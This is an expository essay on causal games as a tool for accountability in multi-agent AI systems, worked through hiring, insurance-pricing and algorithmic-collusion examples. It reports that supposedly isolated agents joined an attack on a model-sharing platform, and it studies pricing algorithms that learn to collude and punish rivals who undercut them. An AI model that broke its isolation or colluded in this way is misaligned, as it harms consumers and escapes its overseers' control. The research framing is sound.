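# Causal Reasoning and Accountability in Systems of Self-Interested AI Agents

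## Why many self-interested agents make accountability a causal question

An agent is a system that chooses actions to further an objective, and that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. Examples include a chess engine, a program that sets petrol prices, and a language model that a company has connected to its email and payment system. Agents form a multi-agent system when they share an environment and can affect what the others do or know. A self-interested agent pursues its own objective, which may differ from those of the other agents, but it need not be conscious or selfish. An agent that looks for cheap hotel rooms and an agent that fills a hotel at the best price may both be doing what their owners want, even though their objectives conflict.

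Accountability means that someone must explain an outcome, answer for it and bear consequences. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that with a single agent, finding out what happened is mostly a matter of keeping records. With several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions. Some failures involve no faulty step, because they arise from how the agents' actions combine.

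### Seeing, changing and looking back

The usual tool for reasoning about causes is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on others and on outside factors. *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka, 2022) uses a textbook example with three variables: lightning, a dropped match and a forest fire. The equation for the fire is "lightning or match", so either one is enough to cause it. Lightning and match depend only on outside factors, such as the weather and an arsonist's decision.

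Suppose that in a given week there is a 10% chance that lightning strikes and an independent 20% chance that someone drops a match. Either one would start a fire, so the chance of a fire is 28%. Three kinds of question about this example have different answers.

A prediction uses one observation to estimate something else. A hiker who sees the forest burning should estimate a 10/28 chance, or about 36%, that lightning struck.

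An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that determines it, from outside the system. If a ranger starts the fire on purpose, the chance of lightning stays at 10%, because fires do not cause lightning. If the ranger instead closes the forest so that nobody can drop a match, the chance of a fire falls from 28% to 10%.

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen. Suppose a forest has burned, and we want to know how likely it is that it would have burned if nobody had dropped a match. We first take the fire as evidence, which raises the chance of lightning to 36%, then remove the match and work out the rest. The chance that the forest would have burned anyway is 36%, whereas before the fire, the chance of it burning without a match was 10%. A court trying the arsonist needs the 36% because the fire has already happened,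 while someone drafting a rule against matches needs the 10%.

Each kind of question requires more knowledge than the one before. Data on which things occur together are enough for prediction. Questions about interventions require knowing which things cause which, and counterfactual questions in general require knowing the equations themselves.

The simplest test of what caused a particular event also uses a counterfactual. An event is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If lightning and a dropped match could each have started a fire alone, neither passes the test, because the other would have started the fire anyway. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that most people find the but-for definition too restrictive, and that the many rival definitions of an actual cause (an event that in fact brought about a particular outcome) show how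 hard it is to agree on one.

### Two agents that respond to each other

The following example introduces agents that react to one another. A supplier's agent decides whether to do the full work on a batch of parts or cut corners, and a buyer's agent decides whether to inspect the batch. Cutting corners saves the supplier 2, but if an inspection uncovers it, the supplier pays a fine of 4 to a regulator. An inspection costs the buyer 1, and undetected bad parts cost the buyer 4. The table gives the payoffs, the numbers that measure how well each outcome serves each agent's objective, with the supplier's first.

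| | Buyer inspects | Buyer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier does the full work | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier cuts corners | −2, −1 | 2, −4 |

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Here neither agent observes anything before it acts, so a policy is a probability of cutting corners or of inspecting. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the buyer never inspects, the supplier does best to cut corners, and inspection then becomes worth its cost. But if the buyer always inspects, the supplier does best to do the full work, and inspection becomes a waste of money. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose at random. The supplier cuts corners a quarter of the time, so the buyer's average cost is the same whether or not it inspects. The buyer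 inspects half the time, so the supplier also does equally well on average with either choice.

If the regulator doubles the fine to 8 and both agents adapt, the supplier still cuts corners a quarter of the time, while the buyer goes from inspecting half of all batches to inspecting a quarter. The fine changes only the buyer's behavior, even though it isn't part of the buyer's payoffs. An analyst who treats the buyer's policy as fixed will wrongly expect the supplier to stop cutting corners, because with half of all batches inspected, cutting corners saves 2 but brings an average fine of 4. Game theorists call this setup an inspection game. The result holds only if the agents reach the equilibrium, and agents that learn slowly or badly might not.

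### The case for a new kind of causal model

The analyst's mistake was to assume independent mechanisms: that one equation in a causal model can change while the others stay as they are. For the forest this is reasonable, since a change in the weather does not alter the habits of arsonists. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, built their case for a new kind of model on the failure of this assumption. Their argument has five steps:

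1. Blame, intent, incentives and fairness are causal notions.
2. Multi-agent systems are becoming more common and more sophisticated, which makes it more urgent to reason about these notions formally.
3. Standard causal models assume that mechanisms are independent.
4. Strategic agents break the assumption, because each agent's policy depends on the policies of the others and on the rest of the game.
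5. A framework for causal analysis of several self-interested agents "would therefore appear to be of great importance".

The step about strategic agents is the best supported. Hammond, Fox and colleagues use causal games, in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. They give every variable a companion that represents the mechanism behind it. For a decision, that mechanism is the agent's policy. They then draw an arrow from a mechanism to a policy wherever changing the mechanism could alter the agent's best choice of policy. For agents that play their best responses to one another, they prove that a test can find these arrows from the structure of the game alone. If the agents choose their policies without regard to anything else in the game, all these arrows disappear and the mechanisms are independent again. How widely the argument applies therefore depends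 on whether agents actually learn of a change and adapt to it.

The paper argues by example that blame and the other notions are causal. Other researchers have already written causal definitions of each. For instance, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if it could benefit from doing so, and a decision is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the person's sex or race been different. These definitions show that the notions can be put in causal terms, but not that they must be.

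A rival approach to responsibility, which doesn't mention causes, holds a group responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it. The two approaches may be closer than they look. Kerkhove, with Mehdi Dastani and Natasha Alechina, converted causal models into games and proved that a group is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when it had a strategy to prevent it. But the proof covers only models with neither chance nor loops, and Kerkhove points out that a model without loops cannot represent agents that depend on each other. The inspection game was hard because its agents depend on each other in this way.

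The growth of multi-agent systems is simply asserted. It takes up part of one sentence in the 2023 paper, with no figures behind it.

### How common such systems are

Later evidence supports part of the claim. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still described groups of advanced agents as "relatively rare", though such groups were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. In January 2026, *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed deployments in claims processing, fraud detection, healthcare diagnostics and software engineering. In August 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending in real time* (Plumb, 2026) reported survey results from the trade publication VentureBeat showing that the median company ran three agent-coordination platforms at once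 and that 21% of companies could not stop runaway spending by agents in real time.

However, a company can run three platforms without its agents ever responding to one another, and there is less evidence that they do. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025 and found mostly simple, closely supervised agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, though that figure may well be out of date. The most direct evidence from mid-2026 comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups and concluded that multi-agent coordination by design "is rare". Coding agents are the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Different employees' assistants also interact through shared documents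 and calendars. Many customer-service systems with several agents only pass a query from one to the next, often with a single agent active at any time. An ordinary log should be enough for accountability in those systems.

Agents are spreading quickly, but those with different owners and objectives do not yet interact often inside companies. Worker agents that share an owner and a task are not self-interested in the sense the argument needs, at least not by design. However, agents do not reliably behave as designed. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

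Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents into three types. One type, miscoordination, is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In one of their experiments, two language models steered cars that had to make way for an ambulance. One model had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the problem does not come from a lack of skill, since each model followed the convention it was trained on.

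Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without making the others worse off. In a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when rival shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

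The ambulance experiment shows why identifying what caused an outcome does not settle who should be held accountable for it. Either car could have cleared the road by moving to the other side, so both pass the but-for test, but neither broke the rule it had learned. Whoever put the two cars on the same road seems a better candidate for blame.

### Accountability written as a causal model

Kacianka goes further than the 2023 paper and proposes expressing accountability itself in structural causal models. On this view, accountability is a way of restricting power, power is the capacity to influence people and outcomes, and influence is a causal relation. An accountability arrangement should therefore appear as a pattern in a system's causal model.

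The thesis does this for several existing definitions, which differ in important ways. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg requires only that someone can punish an agent for failing to explain its decisions. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, requires an audience that can also judge the conduct itself.

Kacianka sets three conditions for responsibility. The person's action must be a cause of the outcome. The person must have had a commitment, from law, contract or custom, to act in a way that would have led to a different outcome. And the choice must have been free. An arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest meets all three. A firefighter whose controlled burn gets out of hand has also caused a fire, but kept to the commitment and deserves no blame. Under this method, a person is not accountable for a harm if no causal path leads to it from their action.

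Kacianka describes causation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The commitments come from outside the causal model, and so do the decisions of the people in it. The model can therefore show what follows if the arsonist drops no match, but not whether a higher fine would have stopped the arsonist. Causal games are meant to answer that second kind of question.

Even the claim of necessity is open to doubt. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable party who answers for it, much as managers answer for their staff, and an organisation can name that party before anything has gone wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point to joint and several liability, a legal doctrine under which an injured party can recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible, without first working out each one's share. Kacianka could reply that a manager who hands over power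 is already part of the causal chain. That is true, but it takes very little causal analysis to establish. The formal methods have to earn their place on harder questions:

- What would a change do, such as a new rule or a higher fine, once the agents have adapted to it?
- Who caused the outcome?
- How much did each agent contribute to it?
- Did any agent intend it?
- Who must answer for it?

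## Predicting effects when a hiring algorithm and an applicant adapt to each other

Hammond and colleagues work out what a new rule changes once the agents know about it and have adapted, using a game small enough to solve by hand. The game is a version of a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which people get an education mainly to show employers what kind of worker they are.

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, each with probability 1/2. The worker knows which and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then observes whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy, and decides whether to offer a job. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard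 worker away. It neither gains nor loses from turning away a lazy worker, and the degree itself doesn't affect its payoff.

The firm's best choice depends on the probability b that an applicant is hard-working. The average payoff is 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 from hiring and −b from rejecting, so hiring is better whenever b is above 1/3. If a degree reveals nothing about the applicant, b is 1/2, so the system does best to hire everyone.

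### The game as a causal model

This causal game has one chance event, the worker's temperament, in addition to the agents' decisions and payoffs. An arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision, because the worker knows their own temperament, and another runs from the worker's decision to the hiring decision, because the system observes the degree. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the system cannot observe temperament. The worker's payoff has incoming arrows from temperament and both decisions, because it depends on all three. The firm's payoff has incoming arrows only from temperament and the hiring decision.

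The game specifies how temperament and the payoffs are determined, but the decisions remain undetermined until the agents choose their policies. It is a causal game only if every choice of policies turns it into an ordinary causal model.

The companion variables for the mechanisms are the share of workers who are hard-working, the two payoff rules and the two policies. If both agents play best responses, the worker's policy has arrows from the share of hard workers, the worker's own payoff rule and the hiring policy. The hiring policy has arrows from the share of hard workers, the firm's payoff rule and the worker's policy. No arrow runs from the firm's payoff rule to the worker's policy, because a worker who knows the hiring policy doesn't also need to know the firm's payoff rule to choose a best response.

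The two policies have arrows to each other, so they form a loop. A loop can have more than one solution, and this one has three kinds:

- Nobody attends. The system hires applicants without degrees, since half of them are hard-working, and the worker gets 5. No graduate ever applies, so the system's probability q of hiring one can be anything from 0 to 1.
- Some hard workers attend. Lazy workers stay away and hard workers attend half the time. The system hires every graduate, since all of them are hard-working. Of the applicants without degrees, exactly 1/3 are hard-working, so the firm does equally well by hiring or rejecting them, and the system hires them with probability 4/5. A hard worker then gets 4 with or without a degree. A lazy one gets 4 without and would get only 3 with.
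- Everyone attends. The system hires graduates, and would hire an applicant without a degree with a probability of at most 3/5. A lazy worker who stayed away would get at most 3, no more than with a degree. The average payoff is 5 minus the average cost of university, which is 3/2, so the worker gets 7/2.

The firm's average payoff is 1/2 in every case, so the firm gains nothing from the worker's spending on university and has no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another.

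### A worker who attends and a worker made to attend

Suppose we learn that a worker went to university and want to predict that worker's payoff. This is a question about observation, so we keep only the equilibria in which the worker could have gone. The payoff is 4 if only some hard workers attend and 7/2 if everyone attends. We don't know which equilibrium holds, so the answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

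Now suppose someone forces the worker to attend, and the hiring system's policy doesn't account for it. This is a post-policy intervention, meaning one made after the agents have fixed their policies. We find its effect by solving the original game and then altering the result. The table compares the two questions.

| | Nobody attends | Some hard workers attend | Everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
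| Share of workers who attend | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Worker's average payoff | 5 | 4 | 7/2 |
| Payoff of a worker who chose to attend | no such worker | 4 | 7/2 |
| Payoff of a worker secretly made to attend | 5q − 3/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 |

The middle column shows the difference between observing that a worker attended university and forcing a worker to attend. A worker who chose to attend must be hard-working and pays only 1 for university, whereas one forced to attend is as likely to be lazy as any other worker and pays 3/2 on average.

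Hammond and colleagues give two answers for the forced worker, −3/2 and 7/2, and Fox (2024) repeats them in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*. The full answer appears to be the whole range between these values. When nobody attends, the forced worker gets a job with probability q, and the payoff is 5q − 3/2. This is −3/2 if the system would reject every graduate and 7/2 if it would hire every graduate, but the paper's list of equilibria allows any q from 0 to 1.

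Past hiring records also would not reveal the probability q, because no graduate has ever applied in that equilibrium. An auditor with access to the hiring system could find q by submitting test applications.

### A rule that everyone knows about

A pre-policy intervention is a change that the agents know about before they choose their policies. To predict its effect, we alter the game first and then solve it, which reverses the order used for a post-policy intervention. The terms "pre-policy" and "post-policy" refer to what the agents know, not to when things happen in the game.

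Suppose a public lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. A degree then reveals nothing about temperament, so the hiring system does best by hiring everyone. The worker gains 5 from being hired and loses 3/2 half the time from attending university, for an expected payoff of 17/4. This is the only possible answer because the lottery replaces the worker's policy, so the worker no longer responds to the system's policy. If the lottery were secret, the payoff could be anything from 7/4 to 17/4, depending on the equilibrium.

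When attendance is forced, the worker's payoff again depends on whether the order is public or secret. If it is public, the system takes into account that graduates are no different from other people and hires them, and the worker gets exactly 7/2. If it is secret, the worker may end up with −3/2.

Whether the public lottery is an improvement depends on what it replaces. A worker who used to get 4 or 7/2 gains from it, but where nobody attended, the worker used to get 5 and so loses 3/4. A regulator could use attendance figures to distinguish these situations, since the share of workers who attend is 0, 1/4 or 1. The regulator could also use the causal game to predict what the hiring system will do under a rule that nobody has tried yet, which attendance figures cannot show.

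### What would have happened otherwise

What a worker who did not attend university would have earned as a payoff with a degree is a counterfactual question, so answering it requires a structural causal game. In such a game, all chance comes from outside factors, and an equation determines every other variable. The procedure is the same as in the forest fire example.

The evidence rules out the equilibrium in which everyone attends. In the equilibrium where some hard workers attend, a worker without a degree has a 1/3 chance of being hard-working, so university would have cost 5/3 on average. The system would have hired this worker, for a payoff of 10/3. In the equilibrium where nobody attends, the lack of a degree gives no information about temperament, and the payoff would have been 5q − 3/2. The answer again appears to be the whole range from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only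 7/2, which is correct when nobody attends and q is 1.

Another difficulty is that an equilibrium fixes how often an agent does something, but not how the agent randomises. To see why this matters, imagine a hiring system that hires half of all graduates and half of everyone else. It has rejected a man without a degree. Would it have hired him with one? Consider three ways to program it:

- The program tosses one coin for the case in which he has a degree and a separate coin for the case in which he has none. The chance that it would have hired him is 1/2.
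- The program tosses a single coin, and heads means a job with or without a degree. It would have rejected him anyway.
- The program tosses a single coin, and heads means a job for a graduate while tails means a job for anyone else. It would certainly have hired him.

The three programs produce the same hiring statistics, so no one can tell them apart from data on past decisions, however much there is. But if the man sued, claiming that he lost the job because he had no degree, the outcome could depend on which program the firm used. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins by default when nothing more is known. They extend this assumption to changes of policy, so that how a coin fell under one policy gives no information about how it would have fallen under another. They note that infinitely many other mechanisms would usually fit the same behavior. With ordinary software, an investigator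 might be able to find out which mechanism was used by reading the code.

Counterfactuals about publicly known changes need one more assumption about how much of the actual equilibrium carries over into the imagined world. Hammond and colleagues recompute every policy, which is simple but can discard evidence about policies that the change could not have affected. They also provide an algorithm that keeps as many of the actual policies as possible. In the hiring game, both methods give the same answers.

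### How much rests on the assumptions

When the answer is a range as wide as −3/2 to 7/2, Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting bounds or asking whether something holds in every equilibrium. The second approach can give a definite answer despite the wide range. For example, secretly forcing the worker to attend doesn't raise the worker's average payoff in any of the equilibria: the payoff falls from 5 to at most 7/2, falls from 4 to 7/2, or stays at 7/2. In any game, secretly forcing an agent's action can't raise that agent's average payoff, because an agent in equilibrium is already playing a best response. Hammond and colleagues also allow the analyst to assign a probability to each equilibrium and get a single number, but the analyst then has to justify the probabilities.

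They also assume a common prior, meaning that all agents know the true probabilities and payoffs of the game. Without this assumption, the lottery can have a very different effect. Suppose the hiring system learned from unrepresentative data and estimates the share of hard workers at 30%, when it is actually 50%. Because 30% is below the threshold of 1/3, the system rejects everyone, and the worker's payoff is −3/4 instead of 17/4. Hammond and colleagues say that the assumption can be relaxed, but that this brings complications they do not address.

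The analyst must also supply a rationality rule, which lists the policies an agent might choose in each situation it could face. The usual rule is that each agent plays a best response. Hammond and colleagues point out that other rules fit equally well, including bounded rationality, under which an agent settles for any policy close enough to the best one. The framework can therefore handle imperfect reasoners, but its answers become less precise, since every exact equilibrium is also an approximate one. Under the lottery, hiring everyone gives the firm 1/2 and rejecting everyone gives it −1/2. If the system settles for anything within 1 of the best, it may reject everyone, and the single answer of 17/4 becomes a range from −3/4 to 17/4.

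How closely a real hiring system follows any such rule is something to find out by testing it. The theory cannot supply that information.

The analyst also has to decide who the agents are. This is easy for one worker and one hiring system, but harder for a large group of programs that work together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses causal games to study when it makes sense to treat such a group as one agent with its own goals.

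### Changes that only some agents know about

In the cases so far, either all the agents knew of a change before choosing their policies or none did. In practice, some agents often know of a change that others do not. The worker may have another job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it has not disclosed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to such cases. It proves that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. It also proves that these operations can always be ordered so that each agent chooses its policy when the game matches that agent's beliefs about it.

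Their algorithm solves the game as it stands, holds fixed the policies of the agents who will learn of no further changes, makes the next change, and repeats. At each step it picks one equilibrium at random, so a single run gives one possible answer rather than the full set.

One of their examples uses the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each decide whether to stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both betray, each gets two. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Each does best to betray, so they serve four years in total. Suppose the authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice. In the game as she sees it, mutual silence is now also an equilibrium. If she chooses between silence and betrayal by tossing a coin, while Bob betrays as before, the expected total rises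 to four and a half years. The reward makes the expected outcome worse because only Alice knows about it.

The method also covers rules that restrict information. Mishra and colleagues consider hiding the worker's degree from the hiring system, which amounts to deleting the arrow between the two decisions. If both sides know of the change, then with the payoffs above, the system hires everyone and nobody goes to university. The worker gets 5, which is better for them than the lottery, and the firm still gets 1/2.

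The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation required. Mishra and colleagues say their algorithm is intractable in general and practical only when there are few agents, few actions and a simple diagram. Fox proves that even checking whether a given set of policies is an equilibrium can be computationally hard. Mishra and colleagues also describe their examples as pedagogical and leave larger tests to future work. Hammond and colleagues had already gone somewhat further by using a simplified model of insurance pricing.

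### A negative result from a related framework

An agent can sometimes gain by announcing its policy in advance. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, one action is better for the first agent whatever the second one does, and the first agent's payoff in the only equilibrium is 2. If it publicly commits to the other action, the second agent changes its response and the first gets 3. If it commits in secret, the second agent doesn't change its response and the first gets only 1 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own payoffs). Economists use the term Stackelberg game for a game in which a leader commits and a follower responds.

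Thumm (2025), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, asked whether causal reasoning improves the players' outcomes in such games. The study, a workshop paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, builds on causal normal form games, which differ from the causal games of Hammond and colleagues. In a causal normal form game, an agent can act on instinct, choose deliberately, or notice what its instinct suggests and use that as information. Thumm let leaders and followers choose among these ways of acting and compared the result with the classical Stackelberg solution.

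There was no improvement in any of 100 game instances, half of them random and half from five types of game that Thumm had designed to favor causal reasoning. A simulation of 240 government contracts also showed no difference in cost or compliance. Thumm explains this by backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first. A follower who plays a best response reacts to the leader's action, regardless of how the leader chose it. A rational leader knows this, and relies on instinct only when instinct picks the same action that deliberation would have picked.

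Thumm anticipates the objection that the result is circular, because the study defines equilibrium by best responses and then finds that best responses remove the advantage. Thumm replies that this is the point, since any solution based on mutual best responses will have the same limitation. If so, the result follows from the argument, and the 100 instances add little. Thumm concludes that we need models of AI agents in which the agents persistently fail to play best responses. However, the experiments used no language models, and Thumm leaves open whether AI agents behave this way.

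The result does little to weaken the case for using causal games as a tool for accountability. Thumm measured whether the players do better when they reason causally. But a regulator who wants to predict the effect of a lottery needs the analyst to reason causally, and the hiring game shows that the analyst's causal reasoning can change the prediction a great deal.

Even as a finding about players, it does not hold in every game. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) covers repeated games in which a hidden factor affects both an agent's instinct and its payoff. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the strength of the evidence and the quality of the lawyers vary from case to case, and the prisoners' instincts respond to these factors even though the prisoners cannot observe them directly. If both always betray, as the classical solution recommends, each gets −1.9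 per round. If their instincts are right, both get 0 by following them. If their instincts are always wrong, following them gives −2.4, but doing the opposite gives 0. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that the payoff gap between the classical solution and one that uses instinct as information can be arbitrarily large.

The findings probably differ because instinct gave a rational player no new information in Thumm's games, whereas here it provides information that the player could not get any other way. Games with reliable and unreliable instincts look identical to an analyst who models only deliberate choices, so an analyst who leaves out the hidden factor can get the payoffs badly wrong even after identifying the right equilibrium.

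## Testing pricing rules and detecting collusion between pricing algorithms

The hiring game is invented, so there are no real results to compare with its predictions. Hammond and colleagues also modelled a real market, UK home insurance, as a causal game to predict the effects of a rule that the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wanted to introduce. The rule is now in force, and the FCA has measured its effects.

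### A ban on charging loyal customers more

UK insurers used to attract customers with a low first-year price and then raise it at each renewal. Customers could avoid the increases by switching every year, but switching took time and effort. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed to stop insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. It expected less switching, higher prices for people who switch, lower prices for people who renew, and a gain for customers on average.

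The model has two firms that set prices by algorithm. Each firm knows whether a customer is already its own, but not whether that customer is willing to switch. A policy costs a firm £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching costs the customer the equivalent of £38. Seventy-two percent of customers are willing to switch, and the rest never do. These figures come from data for 2013 to 2018. Hammond and colleagues also assume that 60% of customers start with the first firm.

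Without the ban, competition for the other firm's customers drives the price for new customers down to cost, £206. A firm can charge its own customers £244, because anyone who leaves for £206 also bears the £38 switching cost. If it charged £296, only the 28% who never switch would stay, and its average profit per existing customer would fall from £38 to £25.20. Every customer gains £296 − £244 = £52, because those who switch also bear £244 in total.

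The ban is a pre-policy intervention, because the firms know of it before they set their prices. Hammond and colleagues solve the changed game and find that the larger firm charges £288 and the smaller one £250. Both prices are above the £206 offered to new customers before the ban, because a firm that cuts its price to win customers from its rival must now give the same cut to all its existing customers, including those who would never have left. An analyst who expected the firms to keep offering £206 would instead conclude that everyone will now pay that price and that the average benefit will rise to £90.

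The average benefit falls to 0.6 × (296 − 288) + 0.4 × (296 − 250) = £23.20, which the paper prints as 23.12. Renewing customers pay more, £250 or £288 instead of £244, which is the opposite of what the FCA expected. Hammond and colleagues then combine the ban with a measure that removes the £38 cost of switching. Both firms now charge £224, and the average benefit rises to £72.

### Ties and unstable prices

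The predicted effect on switching is much less certain. At these prices, some customers are as well off switching as staying, and the model doesn't determine what they do. Before the ban, both firms have such customers. The share of all customers who switch is 0% if none of them leave, 28.8% if only the smaller firm's leave, 43.2% if only the larger firm's leave, and 72% if both firms' leave. After the ban, only the larger firm has such customers, so the share is 0% or 43.2%. Hammond and colleagues weight every equilibrium equally, so the average falls by 14.4 percentage points, from 36% to 21.6%. Without that assumption, the result could be anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2.

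The model's payoffs also don't seem to support all of these equilibria. Suppose the tied customers leave before the ban. A firm that charges £244 then keeps only 28% of its customers, when it could keep them all by charging £243. In an exact equilibrium, therefore, almost nobody switches before the ban, so the ban can hardly reduce switching.

After the ban, no pair of fixed prices is stable, because one firm can always gain by changing its price. If the larger firm's tied customers stay, the smaller firm can cut its price from £250 to £249, win them over and roughly double its profit. If they leave, the larger firm can cut its price from £288 to £287, keep them and more than triple its profit. If the firms take turns to respond, they undercut each other until the larger one charges £287. The smaller firm then earns more by giving up on its rival's customers and charging its own customers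 £296. The larger firm raises its price too, and the undercutting starts again.

The prices of £288 and £250 are close to the bottom of this cycle, and every price in it is above £244. The finding that the ban raises prices for renewing customers therefore still holds, and the model may even understate the increase. The £224 price is also a low point in a cycle. In the exact equilibrium of that game, the firms choose their prices at random and the average benefit is about £61, which is less than £72 but still more than the £52 before the ban.

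### What happened after the real ban

Since January 2022, insurers may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The FCA's package also made it easier to stop automatic renewal, so the real intervention lies somewhere between the two that Hammond and colleagues modelled. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) examined the package's effects for the FCA. Its home insurance data came from 16 firms with about 80% of the market and covered 2019 to early 2024.

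| | Model, before and after the ban | FCA data, before and after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206, then £250 | £176.64, then £222.36 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244, then £250 or £288 | £272.02, then £271.53 |
| Customers who leave their insurer | 36%, then 21.6% | 26%, then 25% |

The increase for new customers is close to the model's prediction partly by luck. Insurers' expected claims cost on an average home policy rose from £92.26 to £137.51 over the same period, largely because of inflation, which would have pushed prices up anyway. Renewing customers paid almost exactly the same as before, even though their insurers' costs had risen.

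To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies. Before 2022, prices in some groups had risen steeply with each year a customer stayed, so the ban affected those groups strongly. In other groups, prices had hardly risen with loyalty. The comparison showed no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices and a fall of £6.63 per policy in motor insurance, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. The home results therefore confirm neither the FCA's forecast of lower prices nor the model's forecast that customers would lose.

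The comparison misses any price change that the two groups of policies share. Policies that the ban hardly affected compete with policies that it affected strongly, so if firms respond to one another, the ban may have changed the prices of both. In the model, both firms raise their prices to renewing customers, and the method would have most trouble detecting a shared increase of this kind.

Chan and colleagues also describe two ways in which insurers may have got around the rule. An insurer with several brands can attract customers to one of them with low prices, later raise that brand's prices for everyone, and then start again with another brand. Or it can sell new customers a cheaper, basic version of its policy and leave existing customers on the old one. The model includes neither option, because a firm in it only chooses a price. A causal game can predict how agents will adapt only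 if the analyst has included the actions they would use.

### Forcing an algorithm to cheat

The insurers in the model charge more after the ban without coordinating. A regulator who saw only their prices could mistake them for a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high together and share the profit. Any member can gain for a while by undercutting the rest, so a cartel needs a way to make cheating unprofitable, usually the threat that the others will cut their prices too. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms maintain such an arrangement without discussing it.

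Prices alone don't show whether firms would punish a competitor for undercutting them, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Testing for the threat requires making one firm cut its price and watching how the others respond. Emilio Calvano and three other economists ran this test on pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

Their market had two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit. If both maximised their profit without regard to the future, they would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous period, which made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate of the long-run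 profit, and updated it after each use:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the algorithms often tried prices at random, but they did so less and less until they always chose the price with the highest estimate. By then they charged well above 1.47, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

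Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. This is a post-policy intervention, since neither algorithm could revise its policy in advance. The rival cut its price in the next period, and over the following periods both returned to their earlier prices. The forced cut lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward cooperation and punish cheating.

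### Whether the threat holds prices up

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms and found the same pattern. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the pairs. The algorithm forced to cut gained an average of 0.035 at first and lost an average of 0.208 later, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

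They then froze the algorithms and ran further tests on them:

- They forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- They paired algorithms that had learned separately. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on the same scale.
- They matched each algorithm with a program that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms had undercut it.
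- They calculated the most profitable way for each algorithm to depart from its usual prices, given how its partner would react. On average it raised profit by 17.5%.

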